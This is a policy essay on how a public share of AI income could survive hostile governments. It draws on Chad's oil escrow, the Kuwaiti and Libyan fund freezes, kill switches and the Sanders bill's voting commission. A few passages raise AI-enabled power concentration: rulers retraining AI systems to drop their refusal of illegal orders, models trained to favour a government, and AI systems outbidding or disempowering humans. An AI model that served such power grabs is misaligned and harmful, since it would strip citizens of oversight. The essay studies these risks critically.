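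A constitution can help by giving everyone the same clear signal that the ruler has broken the rules. People have to notice the violation, agree that it is one and expect others to act. A violation is much easier to recognize when the law requires an equal payment to everyone on July 1 than when it sets a goal like the Sanders bill's "a decent and dignified standard of living". If Congress spent the money on housing one year and health care the next, citizens might never agree that it had broken a promise. Gradual cuts like Alaska's also make agreement difficult, so the law should define even a small underpayment as a breach.

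Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that law can coordinate officials as well as citizens. An official who refuses an illegal order alone may lose their job without stopping the order, but if most officials refuse, the order fails. Officials are more likely to refuse when they all know what the law forbids and expect their colleagues to refuse too. This works only if the ruler depends on human officials. If software made the payments and a few people could change its instructions, far fewer officials could refuse.

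Levinson adds several reasons why an arrangement can become harder to remove over time. Parties that expect to be out of power at times may respect limits that also bind their opponents, as Norway's parties seem to have done with the oil fund. People and organisations also invest in a system and then defend it, as American homeowners and mortgage lenders defend the tax deduction for mortgage interest. An AI dividend should therefore start paying citizens early and give banks, brokers and pension funds something to lose if it is cancelled, and it also requires elections that the ruling party can lose.

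Payments may still be harder to protect than the institutions that make decisions about them. A group that loses one vote in parliament has a reason to keep parliament because it may win the next, but a group that pays for someone else's dividend has no similar reason to keep the dividend. Levinson accepts that policies such as Social Security can also become firmly established, but thinks institutions have an advantage because they settle many questions at once.

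Levinson challenges Acemoglu and Robinson by asking why poor people would be strong enough to defend their right to vote if they are too weak to defend payments from the rich. One possible answer is that many other groups also need elections, so the poor do not have to defend them alone. Supporters of an AI dividend could do the same by putting citizens' shares under the property law, courts and registers that private investors use. A government that weakened those protections would then threaten investors as well.

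## Placing part of the claim beyond the government's reach

Even a well-drafted law protects citizens only while the government obeys its own courts. Someone who doubts that future governments will do so might try to put part of the public's claim where they can't reach it. There are several ways to do this:

- A fund can keep its assets abroad. The host country then has to refuse orders from anyone who takes power illegally. Norway's fund invests only abroad, but a Norwegian government could still bring the money home.
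- A foreign bank or trustee can hold the power to release the money. The money has to keep arriving, and the trustee has to be willing to refuse a government.
- A foreign lender or government can threaten to punish a ruler who cancels the claim. The punishment has to take away something the ruler needs and can't get elsewhere.
- Citizens can control the machines themselves. This works only if the ruler can't quickly replace the machines or take them over.

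### The pipeline from Chad

The World Bank tried both a foreign account and the threat of punishment in Chad, a landlocked African country where the average income in 2000 was about a dollar a day. An Exxon-led group of companies wanted to export Chad's oil through a 1,070-kilometre pipeline to the coast of Cameroon. Exxon refused to go ahead without the World Bank, whose involvement would help protect the companies from seizure by the government and criticism by campaigners (Gould and Winters 2012, *Petroleum blues*).

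The Bank and its private-sector arm financed only about 9 percent of the expected $3.7 billion cost, but Exxon's refusal allowed the Bank to set conditions. In theory, a government will be reluctant to break an agreement if doing so would jeopardise future loans, according to *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation*.

The main condition was a law on how Chad could spend its oil income, which parliament passed in January 1999. The companies would pay Chad's royalties and dividends into an escrow account at Citibank in London, meaning that Citibank would hold the money until Chad had met the agreed terms. After payments on the pipeline loans, Citibank would release the rest only when the World Bank certified that Chad was obeying the law. The law divided each remaining $100 of royalties as follows:

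| Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $10.00 | A fund for future generations, who would have no oil |
| $4.50 | The oil-producing region |
| $72.00 | "Priority sectors" such as health, education and roads |
| $13.50 | Anything the government chose |

A nine-member committee, the Collège, had to approve the spending. Four members came from unions, religious groups and other organisations outside the government. The other five were two members of parliament, a supreme court judge, the director of the treasury and the head of the central bank. Although the committee looked fairly independent, President Idriss Déby had influence over a majority of its members by 2004. His supporters controlled parliament, and he had put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank and chosen a new head of the supreme court. The Collège still criticised overpricing and uncompetitive contracts that year, but it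 could not make the government act on its findings.

The law also had large gaps. It did not cover taxes on the oil companies or any oil from new fields, and *Requiem for a Pipedream* (Sharp, 2011) estimates that it ended up covering less than half of Chad's oil income. It also did not cover a $25 million bonus that the companies paid in 2000, and Chad spent about $4.5 million of this on weapons. The Bank threatened to delay debt relief but then did nothing.

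### How Chad took back control

Oil began to flow in 2003, about a year early. By late 2005, Déby faced a growing rebellion, and on December 29 Chad changed the law without the Bank's consent. It abolished the fund for future generations, took the $36 million in it, doubled the share of income the government could spend freely, and made security a priority sector. About a week later, the Bank suspended $124 million of loans and froze the London account, which held $125 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*.

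Chad responded by ordering the oil companies to pay it directly. The companies stopped paying into the account for a time, with the World Bank's permission, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). One interviewee told the evaluators that the protection for the revenue had turned out to be flimsy.

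Chad also threatened to halt oil production at the end of April 2006 unless the Bank released the money or the companies paid at least $100 million. The Bank backed down three days before the deadline (Mekay 2006). It resumed lending, agreed to release the frozen money in three monthly installments and accepted the end of the fund for future generations.

In July 2006 Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its budget on priority sectors. This looked stricter than the original law because it covered all the government's money, but the actual share in 2007 was about 58 percent. In September 2008 Chad repaid early the $65.7 million it still owed on the pipeline and two related projects, and the World Bank ended its role in managing Chad's oil income. The repayment equaled only about 13 days of Chad's oil income that year. The Bank's evaluators report that the Bank had asked for the money, whereas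 International Crisis Group's *Oil in Chad* (2010) describes the repayment as offered by Chad.

### Why the penalties failed

The suspension of loans failed mainly because oil had become much more expensive than the Bank expected when it designed the arrangement.

| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel | $15.25 | $65 (average for 2004–07) |
| Chad's yearly oil income | about $62 million (average for 2005–08) | $1.2 billion (2007) |
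| Time needed to earn $124 million from oil | two years | about five weeks |

Losing the loans would have hurt Chad badly at the expected oil price, but the actual price was high enough that Chad could easily do without them. A fixed penalty for cancelling an AI dividend would have the same weakness, because it would matter less as AI income grew.

The frozen account failed because the Bank controlled the money already in London but not the next payment. The companies had spent billions of dollars on wells and a pipeline they could not move. They also wanted new concessions and feared that Chad would turn to Chinese competitors. International Crisis Group therefore calls the companies "the weak link". *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters, 2007) explains the Bank's retreat with the theory that foreign investors can demand a lot before they build anything, but the host government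 has the stronger bargaining position once they have invested.

Chad was an especially hard test. Rebels reached the edge of the capital in April 2006, and a ruler who may lose power within weeks will care little about future loans. But rulers are probably most likely to raid a public fund in an emergency, so an outside guarantee that fails in emergencies offers little protection.

The evaluators believe priority sectors still received more money than they would have without the Bank. This is plausible, even though much of the money was wasted and yearly military spending rose from $14 million in 2000 to $315 million in 2009. *Betting on oil* argues, more pessimistically, that outside attempts to improve how undemocratic governments use oil money are unlikely to work and may do harm.

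The Bank had briefly considered paying part of the income directly to citizens, but rejected this as impractical and too great an intrusion on Chad's sovereignty. Direct payments might not have stopped Déby from changing the law. But without them, no citizen lost a payment they were used to receiving when the law changed, so the Bank had few allies inside the country.

### Kuwait's money and Libya's

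Foreign custody made a much bigger difference when Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. That day, Kuwait's finance minister hastily signed a letter that gave managers abroad control of the country's investment fund and other state bodies. *Hong Kong* (1990), a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, describes the problems this caused for fund managers and says some of their lawyers questioned the letter.

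Iraq had Kuwait's oil wells and ministries but could not get at its foreign savings. Western governments froze Kuwait's assets to keep them from Iraq, including about $50 billion in London. Within seven weeks the fund's London office was investing again, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kuwaiti Assets Are Back in Business*. The office also acted as finance ministry for the government in exile and sent it money in Saudi Arabia, according to the Kuwait Investment Authority's *About KIA*. Al Majalla's *How Iraq's invasion of Kuwait dealt a lasting economic blow* reports that Kuwait used about $17 billion of the fund to pay for its liberation, support its citizens and run the exiled government.

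This worked because Britain and the United States still recognised the exiled Kuwaiti rulers and wanted them back. If Britain had recognised a government installed by Iraq, the London office might have had to obey it. British officials also hoped that having the office in London would help British companies win rebuilding contracts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kuwait Promises Work for Britain*.

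In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi promised to "cleanse Libya, house by house" of his opponents. Three days later the United States froze nearly $30 billion of Libyan state assets, according to the investigative group The Sentry (2026). In March the UN Security Council froze the assets of the Libyan Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The freezes kept the money from a ruler who was attacking his own people, as someone who distrusts future governments would want.

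But the freeze outlasted Gaddafi, who died that October, and was still in place in March 2026. It covers at least half of a fund worth around $70 billion, according to International Crisis Group (2025). In 2016 the Security Council said it would consider changes once a unity government controlled the fund, according to Reuters' *UN sanctions change possible when Libya government controls wealth fund* (2016). Rival Libyan governments in the east and west have failed to get the money released, according to Alhurra's *The Hunt for Libya's Billions*.

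The fund could not reinvest its frozen cash until the Council changed the rules in January 2025, according to The National's *Breakthrough for Libya as UN eases sanctions* (2025). If $10 billion earned nothing for 14 years while prices rose by 2.5 percent a year, it would lose almost 30 percent of its purchasing power.

Kuwait got its money back within weeks because the host governments agreed on who its rightful rulers were. Libyans have waited 15 years for theirs, partly because nobody can agree on who should control it. People who move assets abroad therefore depend less on their own government but more on the host country's.

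Dividing the assets among several hosts reduces the risk that citizens lose access to all of them. Suppose each host has a 10 percent chance of freezing its share at some point. With five hosts that act independently, the chance that all of them do so is one in 100,000, although the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. In practice the risk of losing access to everything is higher, because allies often act together and a UN freeze applies everywhere.

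### Moving AI shares abroad

A share in an AI company is harder to protect abroad than cash, because its value depends on the law of the company's home country. A Swiss trustee could hold Americans' shares in OpenAI, but an American government that ignored its courts could still cancel those shares, order OpenAI to stop paying dividends on them, or seize any data centre in the United States. Chad's government had much the same power over the oil companies, and they obeyed it.

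Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States or China, so these two governments would have power over most of the income wherever the share certificates were kept. A foreign trustee could give Americans better protection if it held assets outside the United States, which a public fund could buy gradually. If a 22 percent public stake paid $450 a year per person, the fund could send $150 of that to the trustee to invest abroad. With a 5 percent return, the trustee would hold about $5,000 for each person after 20 years, enough to pay them $250 a year.

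A foreign trustee could keep this money from a ruler, which would reduce what the ruler could gain by cancelling the claim. But the trustee might not be able to get the money to citizens, because a ruler who controls the banks can block payments from abroad or take them when they arrive. The trust's terms should at least let the trustee keep investing during a dispute, so that the money doesn't lie idle as Libya's did, though the host country could overrule those terms.

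A treaty could add a penalty for ending the payments. Many countries have treaties that let foreign investors take a government to arbitration if it seizes their property. These might help a Kenyan public fund that owned American AI shares, but they generally don't protect people from their own government. A new treaty could require each member to pay its own citizens a share of AI income and allow the other members to impose sanctions if it stopped. Congress could still override the treaty within the United States by passing a later law, so the protection would come mainly from the sanctions.

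Those sanctions would have to hurt the countries with the most AI, but other countries might need American AI more than the United States needed their loans or trade. Chips are a possible exception. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of those chips. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could stop supplies to a country that cancelled its citizens' share, that country would lose more as its AI industry grew, whereas the loss from a withheld World Bank loan is fixed.

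However, ASML and TSMC would lose some of their best customers, so they would probably resist, as the oil companies did in Chad. Taiwan also relies on American military support and would be reluctant to punish the United States. Such a treaty would be more realistic if countries signed it before any of them had built a self-sufficient chip industry.

### Letting citizens switch off the machines

Trammell and Ho describe kill switches that would let citizens shut down equipment they own. These switches would not depend on foreigners. Owners might also be able to direct or even destroy the equipment.

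After the Industrial Revolution, employers needed skilled workers. Many of these workers lived close together in cities and could read, which made it easier for them to organise and stop work if the elite refused them political rights. If robots did all the work, a strike would not hurt a ruler, but people who could switch off the robots would have a similar power.

If citizens' equipment produced 22 percent of a country's AI output and half the owners switched theirs off, AI output would fall by 11 percent for as long as the dispute lasted. Because this loss would be ongoing and would be larger in a richer AI economy, it could protect a growing dividend. The owners would lose income too, as strikers do, and people with no wages might not be able to hold out for long.

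Trammell and Ho warn that a badly designed mechanism for destroying critical infrastructure would carry "immense risks". A hostile state might gain control of it, or a few angry owners might cut off services that others need to survive. It would be safer to allow only temporary shutdowns, and only when many owners agreed. But somebody would then have to run the system that counted their votes, and a ruler could try to take it over.

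The state might also have to install the switches, since Trammell and Ho suggest it could do this more cheaply, or at least faster, than millions of small shareholders. Citizens would then rely on the government to build a device meant to restrain it. A later ruler could leave the switches out of new equipment. Because AI chips lose their value quickly, citizens would soon be able to switch off very little that mattered.

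## Deciding who votes the public's shares

A share usually gives its owner a vote as well as a dividend. Shareholders elect a company's directors, who choose the chief executive and decide how much profit to pay out. If the government votes half the shares of every large AI company, it may end up running those companies, which would give more power to the rulers the fund is meant to protect citizens from.

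Public ownership can provide income without votes, or votes with little income. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) therefore asks separately which kinds of ownership share AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The table compares four arrangements.

| Who votes | Citizens' income | Safety of AI | Risk that a leader uses the companies to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | It can demand dividends, but may prefer other uses for the money | It can force changes quickly if it wants to | Highest |
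| An independent board | Probably the best protected | The board can press for caution if its rules allow | Depends on who appoints and removes the board |
| Citizens | They can elect directors who pay dividends, if enough of them vote | Uncertain, because caution may cost voters money | Lower, unless the government casts unused votes |
| Nobody | Private owners decide how much everyone gets | Has to come from law | Lowest from the government, but private owners keep control |

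### What each arrangement involves

A government can control a company with very few shares. A golden share is a special share that usually lets its holder veto certain decisions. According to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, the Trump administration obtained one in US Steel when it approved Nippon Steel's takeover of the company, and Trump can use the vetoes personally while he is president. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) argues that the government should hold golden shares in the leading AI firms too, because control matters more than revenue if AI could do massive damage. However, a golden share pays citizens almost nothing, and a leader can misuse it without anyone else's help.

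An independent board makes it harder for politicians to control how the shares are voted. The Hoover Institution considers Canada's public pension fund the clearest example. Its directors, chosen for their expertise, appoint the managers and decide how to invest more than C$700 billion. The federal government can't change the fund's governing law without broad agreement from the provinces. Norway's fund has other safeguards. It may hold no more than 10 percent of the votes in a listed company, and it publishes how it will vote five days before each shareholder meeting.

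The United States considered a similar fund in the 1930s, when Congress planned a large reserve for Social Security. According to the Hoover Institution, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, business groups and many supporters of the New Deal feared what Washington might do with so much money. Congress therefore allowed the reserve to hold only government debt. This kept the government out of company boardrooms, but it also left the public without a share of company profits.

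An American board might be more independent if it were not a federal body. Congress could divide the public's shares among 50 state trusts by population. The president could not fire their trustees. If the public owned half of a company, California's trust would have just under 6 percent of the votes. A party that controlled many states could still coordinate their trusts' votes, but it would have to persuade many people.

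Citizens could also vote the shares themselves. *Sharing the Algorithm* (Bearer-Friend and Polcz, 2025), the paper behind the Sanders bill, argues that this probably wouldn't give the public much influence, because most small shareholders are passive. One solution is to let people choose a voting policy once, such as a trade union's, a consumer group's or one that aims only for profit. Some large fund managers already offer investors a similar choice.

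Most people would probably never choose a voting policy, so the rule for casting their votes would matter a great deal. If a company has 200 votes, citizens own 100 of them in equal shares, and a fifth of citizens choose a policy, the rule would decide the other 80 public votes.

| What happens to the other citizens' votes | Votes that citizens direct | Votes that the government directs |
|---|---|---|
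| Nobody casts them | 20 | 0 |
| They follow the choices of citizens who did choose | 100 | 0 |
| The government casts them | 20 | 80 |

The middle rule seems best, although it lets a fifth of citizens decide for everyone. Under the last rule, the government would have almost as much power as if citizens had no votes.

Finally, the public could own shares without votes. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Baker proposes that all companies, not just AI companies, hand over non-voting shares as a form of corporate income tax. At a 25 percent tax rate, each company would hand over 25 percent of its shares. Investors don't necessarily value non-voting shares much less than voting ones. Alphabet's, for example, usually trade close to the price of its ordinary voting shares.

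But private owners could keep profits inside the company, or move them to another company that the public doesn't own. The law should guarantee the public the same payment per share as other shareholders and let citizens sue if managers divert profits. A later Congress could also add votes to the shares. If citizens held the shares in their own names, the votes would at least go to them and not the president.

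### The votes in the Sanders bill

The U.S. Senate bill would give all the public's votes to a seven-member commission. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The bill goes further than the academic proposal it is based on, *Sharing the Algorithm*, which did not include a controlling stake. Bearer-Friend said in GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* that he and his co-author had never specified a tax rate.

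With half of all votes, the commission would usually have more than half of the votes cast. If a company had 200 votes and private shareholders used only 80 of their 100, the commission would win by 100 to 80. When candidates compete for seats on the board of a large American company, those with the most votes normally win, so the commission could often fill every seat. Sanders had written in the New York Times of "equal representation on each company's board" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*), but the bill tells the commission to take as many seats as its shares allow.

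Founders who control their companies through special shares would lose that control. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, so a founder with 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent. A company that underpaid the tax would have to raise the public's stake to 60 percent, which would give the commission a majority. The Treasury would decide whether a company had underpaid, but the company could challenge the decision in court.

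The commission's directors would have to put its goals, such as public safety and financial solvency, above profit. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. This could make AI safer, because a director could vote to delay a dangerous model without worrying about a lawsuit over lost revenue. It would do less for citizens' income, because a company that breaks even every year is solvent but has no profits to pay out.

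The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies. This should stop it from fixing prices, but it might also prevent some of the most useful safety measures. If one lab delays a model for more testing, its rivals can take its customers, so each lab would find it easier to wait if the others waited too. A commission that voted for all of them to wait would probably be coordinating competitors. An explicit exception for safety would fix this, though the commission could misuse it to restrict competition.

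### What a president with a loyal Congress could do

If the president's party controls both houses of Congress, its leaders can put loyal people on their lists for the president to nominate and the Senate to confirm. No more than four members may belong to the president's party, but the other three could be independents who usually agree with the president. If any member objects later, the president can probably fire them, now that the Supreme Court has rejected similar job protection at the FTC.

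The commission then fills company boards at the next shareholder meetings, and the new directors replace any chief executive who resists. Within a year or two, the president's allies could run the main AI labs, chip makers, data centres and robot makers. They could give the president's staff private access to the best models, hand over what opponents had typed into chatbots, or train models to favour the government. Some of this would be illegal, but someone would have to discover it and find a prosecutor willing to act.

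The ban on coordination would not help much, since it covers only companies that compete in the same market. A lab and its chip supplier don't compete, so the commission could tell the supplier's directors to cut off a lab that had offended the president. The ban also doesn't cover conduct unrelated to competition, such as every lab refusing to serve the same newspaper.

The disclosure rules would reveal only part of this. The public would see how the commission voted for directors, but only after the meetings. A yearly report would describe the main positions its directors had taken but leave out confidential information that could affect share prices. Orders that directors gave managers in private might never be made public.

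People with very different politics worry about this danger. Ritz (2026), in *Liberals Must Oppose Nationalizing AI*, points out that sovereign wealth funds normally take small stakes in many companies, while the bill would give the government power to dictate to the industry's leaders. Baker, who writes from the left, warns that Americans have elected Trump twice and could elect someone like him again. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) makes a libertarian case against the same control, which it compares to Trump's own policies.

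Supporters could reply that a president can already put heavy pressure on companies without owning them. About two weeks before the government took its stake in Intel in 2025, Trump called for the company's chief executive to resign. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* describes how government directives forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. A president with a loyal Congress could also take over the labs through a new law.

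These are fair points, but votes would still add a lot to a president's power. A company under outside pressure can refuse, go to court or tell the press, but a shareholder with half the votes can replace the people who would refuse. A new law would take time and attract attention, whereas the bill would create the means of control in advance, and that control could outlast the loyal Congress. Such control would also make the public's income easier to take back, because a ruler with obedient AI companies would need less help from officials and voters.

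### Whether an owner would regulate less

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but reject half-ownership as the way to achieve them. In their essay for Schneier on Security, they argue that a government that profits from AI will want to weaken regulation, suppress competition and sell more chips. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports a similar warning from the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who expects the government to "think twice" before acting against a company it partly owns. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* adds that the government would be a major customer of the companies it regulated.

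The next table shows how much of the loss would fall on the public if a safety rule cost AI companies $20 billion a year in profit. This assumes that profits are taxed at 21 percent and that companies pay out everything left after tax.

| Public's stake | Lost tax | Lost dividends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.2 billion | $0 | $4.2 billion |
| 22% | $4.2 billion | $3.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
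| 50% | $4.2 billion | $7.9 billion | $12.1 billion |

Half-ownership nearly triples the cost of the rule to the public. If the rule prevents $30 billion of harm to Americans, it is still worth having at every level of ownership. But voters and politicians may notice a smaller dividend and overlook the harm, especially if it falls on foreigners or is a small chance of a disaster, as with many of the most serious risks from AI.

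Some evidence suggests that governments enforce rules less strictly against organizations they own. Konisky and Teodoro found in 2016 that American public bodies violated clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private firms and were less likely to be penalized. But those bodies ran the facilities themselves, so the finding may not apply well to a government that only owns shares.

The essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders cites Norway as evidence, saying that the country's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Norway's dependence comes mainly from oil taxes and state-owned oil interests at home, not from its fund's small shareholdings abroad. Norway has also taxed carbon emissions from offshore oil since 1991. A better example is from November 2025, when Norway's parliament suspended the rules under which the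 fund sells shares on ethical grounds. The government feared that those rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

Schneier and his co-author would tax AI companies and have the government build its own AI models as a public alternative. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus, which is unusually transparent but much less capable than the leading commercial models. A tax would not remove the conflict of interest, because a government that taxes the electricity data centres use also gains when they use more. A public model could push private companies to behave better, but it would bring citizens no income, and a president might try to control it too.

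Non-voting shares don't remove this conflict, because it comes from the income. Citizens may feel it too. In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, Nolan fears that people who receive AI dividends will start to think like investors and worry less about lost jobs or superintelligence. Margalit and Shayo's experiment gives this some support, since investing moved people to the right on economic questions. But the effects were modest, and many shareholders still want strict rules for companies.

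Sanders wants regulation as well as public ownership. In September he called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Either measure would probably reduce the value of his proposed fund, and Congress might find it harder to vote for one after promising people dividends.

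### What the companies may want in return

Some critics are suspicious of AI companies' interest in public ownership. Zuckerman suggests that a fund may simply protect the companies from regulation and competition, including competition from China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman wants to please Trump or win government contracts.

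Outsiders can't be sure why a company gives away shares, but they can check what it receives. If labs that gave away shares then received lighter rules, faster approvals or more contracts than other labs, the suspicion that they were trading shares for favors would look justified. A law that takes the same percentage from every company leaves less room for such bargains than a private deal does. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make this argument for the Sanders bill. They also warn that a privately negotiated stake would probably carry no votes and that a later administration could undo it.

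The comparison between the bill's commission and the Federal Reserve is less convincing, because the commission would probably not have the Federal Reserve's legal protection from the president.

### The case for keeping the votes

Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends voting shares as a more direct way for the government to steer AI companies towards the public good. This influence is their main advantage over a tax or non-voting shares, which cannot provide it. A director can see a company's plans and object early, whereas a regulator has to predict which conduct will be harmful and write a rule against it, and may learn about a dangerous model only after its release.

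Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think the argument over socialism distracts from whether the public will have any say in how a few companies change work and public life. They criticise the lack of public debate before the Trump administration's deals, but they don't think governments should give up public shareholding because of it. Governments in Europe and Asia commonly own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault.

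Some of this disagreement is about facts. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* claims that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation". The chip maker TSMC is a clear counterexample, since Taiwan's government provided almost half of its original capital in 1987. Its success shows that state ownership doesn't always fail, though not that it usually works. Another factual question is the effect on investment. *Sharing the Algorithm* accepts that its tax would reduce investment in AI and might delay some development, but considers this less serious than the harm AI is already doing.

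More research could also show how often governments regulate their own companies less strictly and whether dividends make voters oppose regulation. But better evidence would not settle whether a democratic majority should be able to overrule private owners, or how much risk of dictatorship is acceptable in exchange for more influence over AI. Jacobin and the Volokh Conspiracy would probably still disagree about overruling private owners even if they agreed on every fact.

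Non-voting shares in citizens' own names look safest if the public's claim has to survive a bad government. Citizens would receive the income without giving a president a new way to run the companies. AI safety would then depend on regulators, who should not help manage the fund or have budgets that rise with AI profits. If the public also wants a say in how the companies are run, it could attach votes to a small part of its stake, perhaps 10 percent of each company, and divide those votes among the state trusts.

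## Testing the claim against a regime that does not need its citizens

If the public's shares carried no votes, a bad government could not use them to run AI companies, but it might still want the money. Suppose a ruling group controls AI systems that do almost all the work, produce almost all the tax revenue and staff the police and the army. The group would no longer need its citizens and could keep their dividends.

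*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, one that is unlikely but would do great damage.

### What the ruler would still lose

Automation would remove some of the costs of cancelling the dividends and leave others in place.

| Cost of cancelling | If AI does the work and the policing |
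|---|---|
| Output lost when people strike or work less | Falls to zero |
| Tax on that output | Falls to zero |
| Unrest | Shrinks, perhaps almost to zero |
| Refusals by officials and soldiers | Shrink to the few people who control the AI systems |
| Investment lost because other owners are afraid | Remains if the ruler still needs those owners |
| Penalties from abroad | Remain if foreigners control something the ruler needs |

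Even a dictator now needs people to staff the security forces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this restrains governments. A government can't harm the groups its soldiers and police come from too much, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let the state stop protests before they begin.

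AI systems that run police forces and payment offices could still refuse illegal orders if developers trained them to. But a ruler who controlled the training could remove this behaviour from every copy at once, which no dictator has been able to do with soldiers.

The last two costs don't depend on ordinary citizens. Other countries might still control the supply of chips, and private investors might still own companies that the ruler can't run without those investors. Switches on citizens' own machines could also restore something like the power to strike, if the ruler left the switches working.

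### Revolt with little chance of success

In the voting model, the rich gave up power because a revolt would have succeeded. In the earlier example, 80 poor people and 20 rich people together earned $2 million a year. Suppose machines now produce all of this income and the rich receive it. A successful revolt would still destroy half the economy and give each poor person $12,500 a year, but a failed one would leave them with nothing.

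People who already have nothing would revolt even if the chance of success were small. To prevent a revolt, the rich have to pay each poor person at least as much as that person would gain on average by revolting.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Yearly payment to each poor person | Total cost to the rich |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% | $1,250 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $125 | $10,000 |
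| 0% | $0 | $0 |

The payment falls in proportion to a revolt's chance of success, so better surveillance would save the regime more than it cost long before it made revolt impossible. Actual payments would probably be even lower, because people who join a failed revolt may be killed.

This leaves out the law, which might still favour citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model what happens when citizens have legal power and an elite can buy actual power. The two groups compete each year, and the stronger one sets the rules. The elite's strength comes from what its members spend on things like lobbying, bribery and private armed groups. Citizens' strength, P, has three sources:

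P = φU + ω + η

U is what citizens themselves spend on politics, and φ is the strength that each dollar buys. The second source, ω, is how well citizens organise that year, which nobody can predict. The third, η, is the advantage that democracy gives citizens by law.

Because the elite is small, each member gains far more from winning than each citizen does, so in the model the elite spends money on power and citizens spend none. If citizens gain more legal power, the elite spends more to compensate. If this spending is as effective in a democracy as in a dictatorship, the increase exactly offsets the legal change, and the elite gets its way as often as before.

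Very strong legal protection can prevent this. If citizens, even in their worst-organised year, would beat an elite that spent nothing, the elite may stop trying, and democracy can last indefinitely. Whether this happens may depend on what both sides expect.

The formula helps to show what full automation would change, although Acemoglu and Robinson did not write it with AI in mind. Citizens without wages would have little to spend, and automated police could stop them from organising, so only η would be left.

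Suppose an elite would gain $7 trillion by cancelling the public's shares. The law gives citizens 60 units of strength, and organising changes that by anywhere from −20 to +80 units, with every value equally likely. The elite pays $100 billion for each unit of its own strength.

| Situation | Units that guarantee victory | Cost | Elite's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens can organise | 140 | $14 trillion | −$7 trillion |
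| Citizens can't organise | 60 | $6 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Citizens can't organise, and AI halves the cost of power | 60 | $3 trillion | $4 trillion |
| The same, but the law is twice as strong | 120 | $6 trillion | $1 trillion |

In the first row, the elite can't profit by spending less, either. Each additional unit costs $100 billion and raises the elite's chance of winning by at most one percentage point, which is worth $70 billion. Once citizens can't organise, the law only determines how much it costs to cancel their shares. Better drafting raises that cost, but it falls again when power gets cheaper.

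### Why ownership might not be enough

Drago and Laine, who expect AI to weaken governments' reasons for looking after people, suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would worry if rich countries' revenue became more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's.

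They don't think the threat of revolt offers much protection, because surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that threat. They draw a comparison with ancient warfare, where bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots had the best weapons and dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread out again. AI weapons may be more like bronze if they depend on data centres that few people control.

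Competition between countries could add to the pressure, because a state that spends its AI revenue on people may fall behind one that spends it on more AI. This seems less serious if sharing costs rulers little once output is vast, though Drago and Laine answer that greed and rivalry have no natural limit.

A public share could even weaken citizens if the state hands out the money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government's payments, which would give the government economic leverage over them. For example, it could stop paying anyone who joined a protest. This is a good reason to prefer shares that pay out without the government's help, but a weaker reason to oppose sharing the income at all.

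Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, a milder one in which people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, and a worse one in which they can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They discuss remedies such as taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and they say nobody has a plausible concrete plan for preventing the problem.

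*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that human owners could lose control even if nobody seized anything. The essay compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. The essay gives five reasons why this could happen to humans too:

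- New kinds of capital become more valuable than old ones, as factories did compared with farmland.
- Investors can't buy a piece of everything, because much of the growth comes from new companies that are closed to them.
- Owners can't capture all the gains, since they don't know in advance how valuable each new business will be.
- Rapid growth keeps adding new capital, and newcomers own some of it.
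- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know more still.

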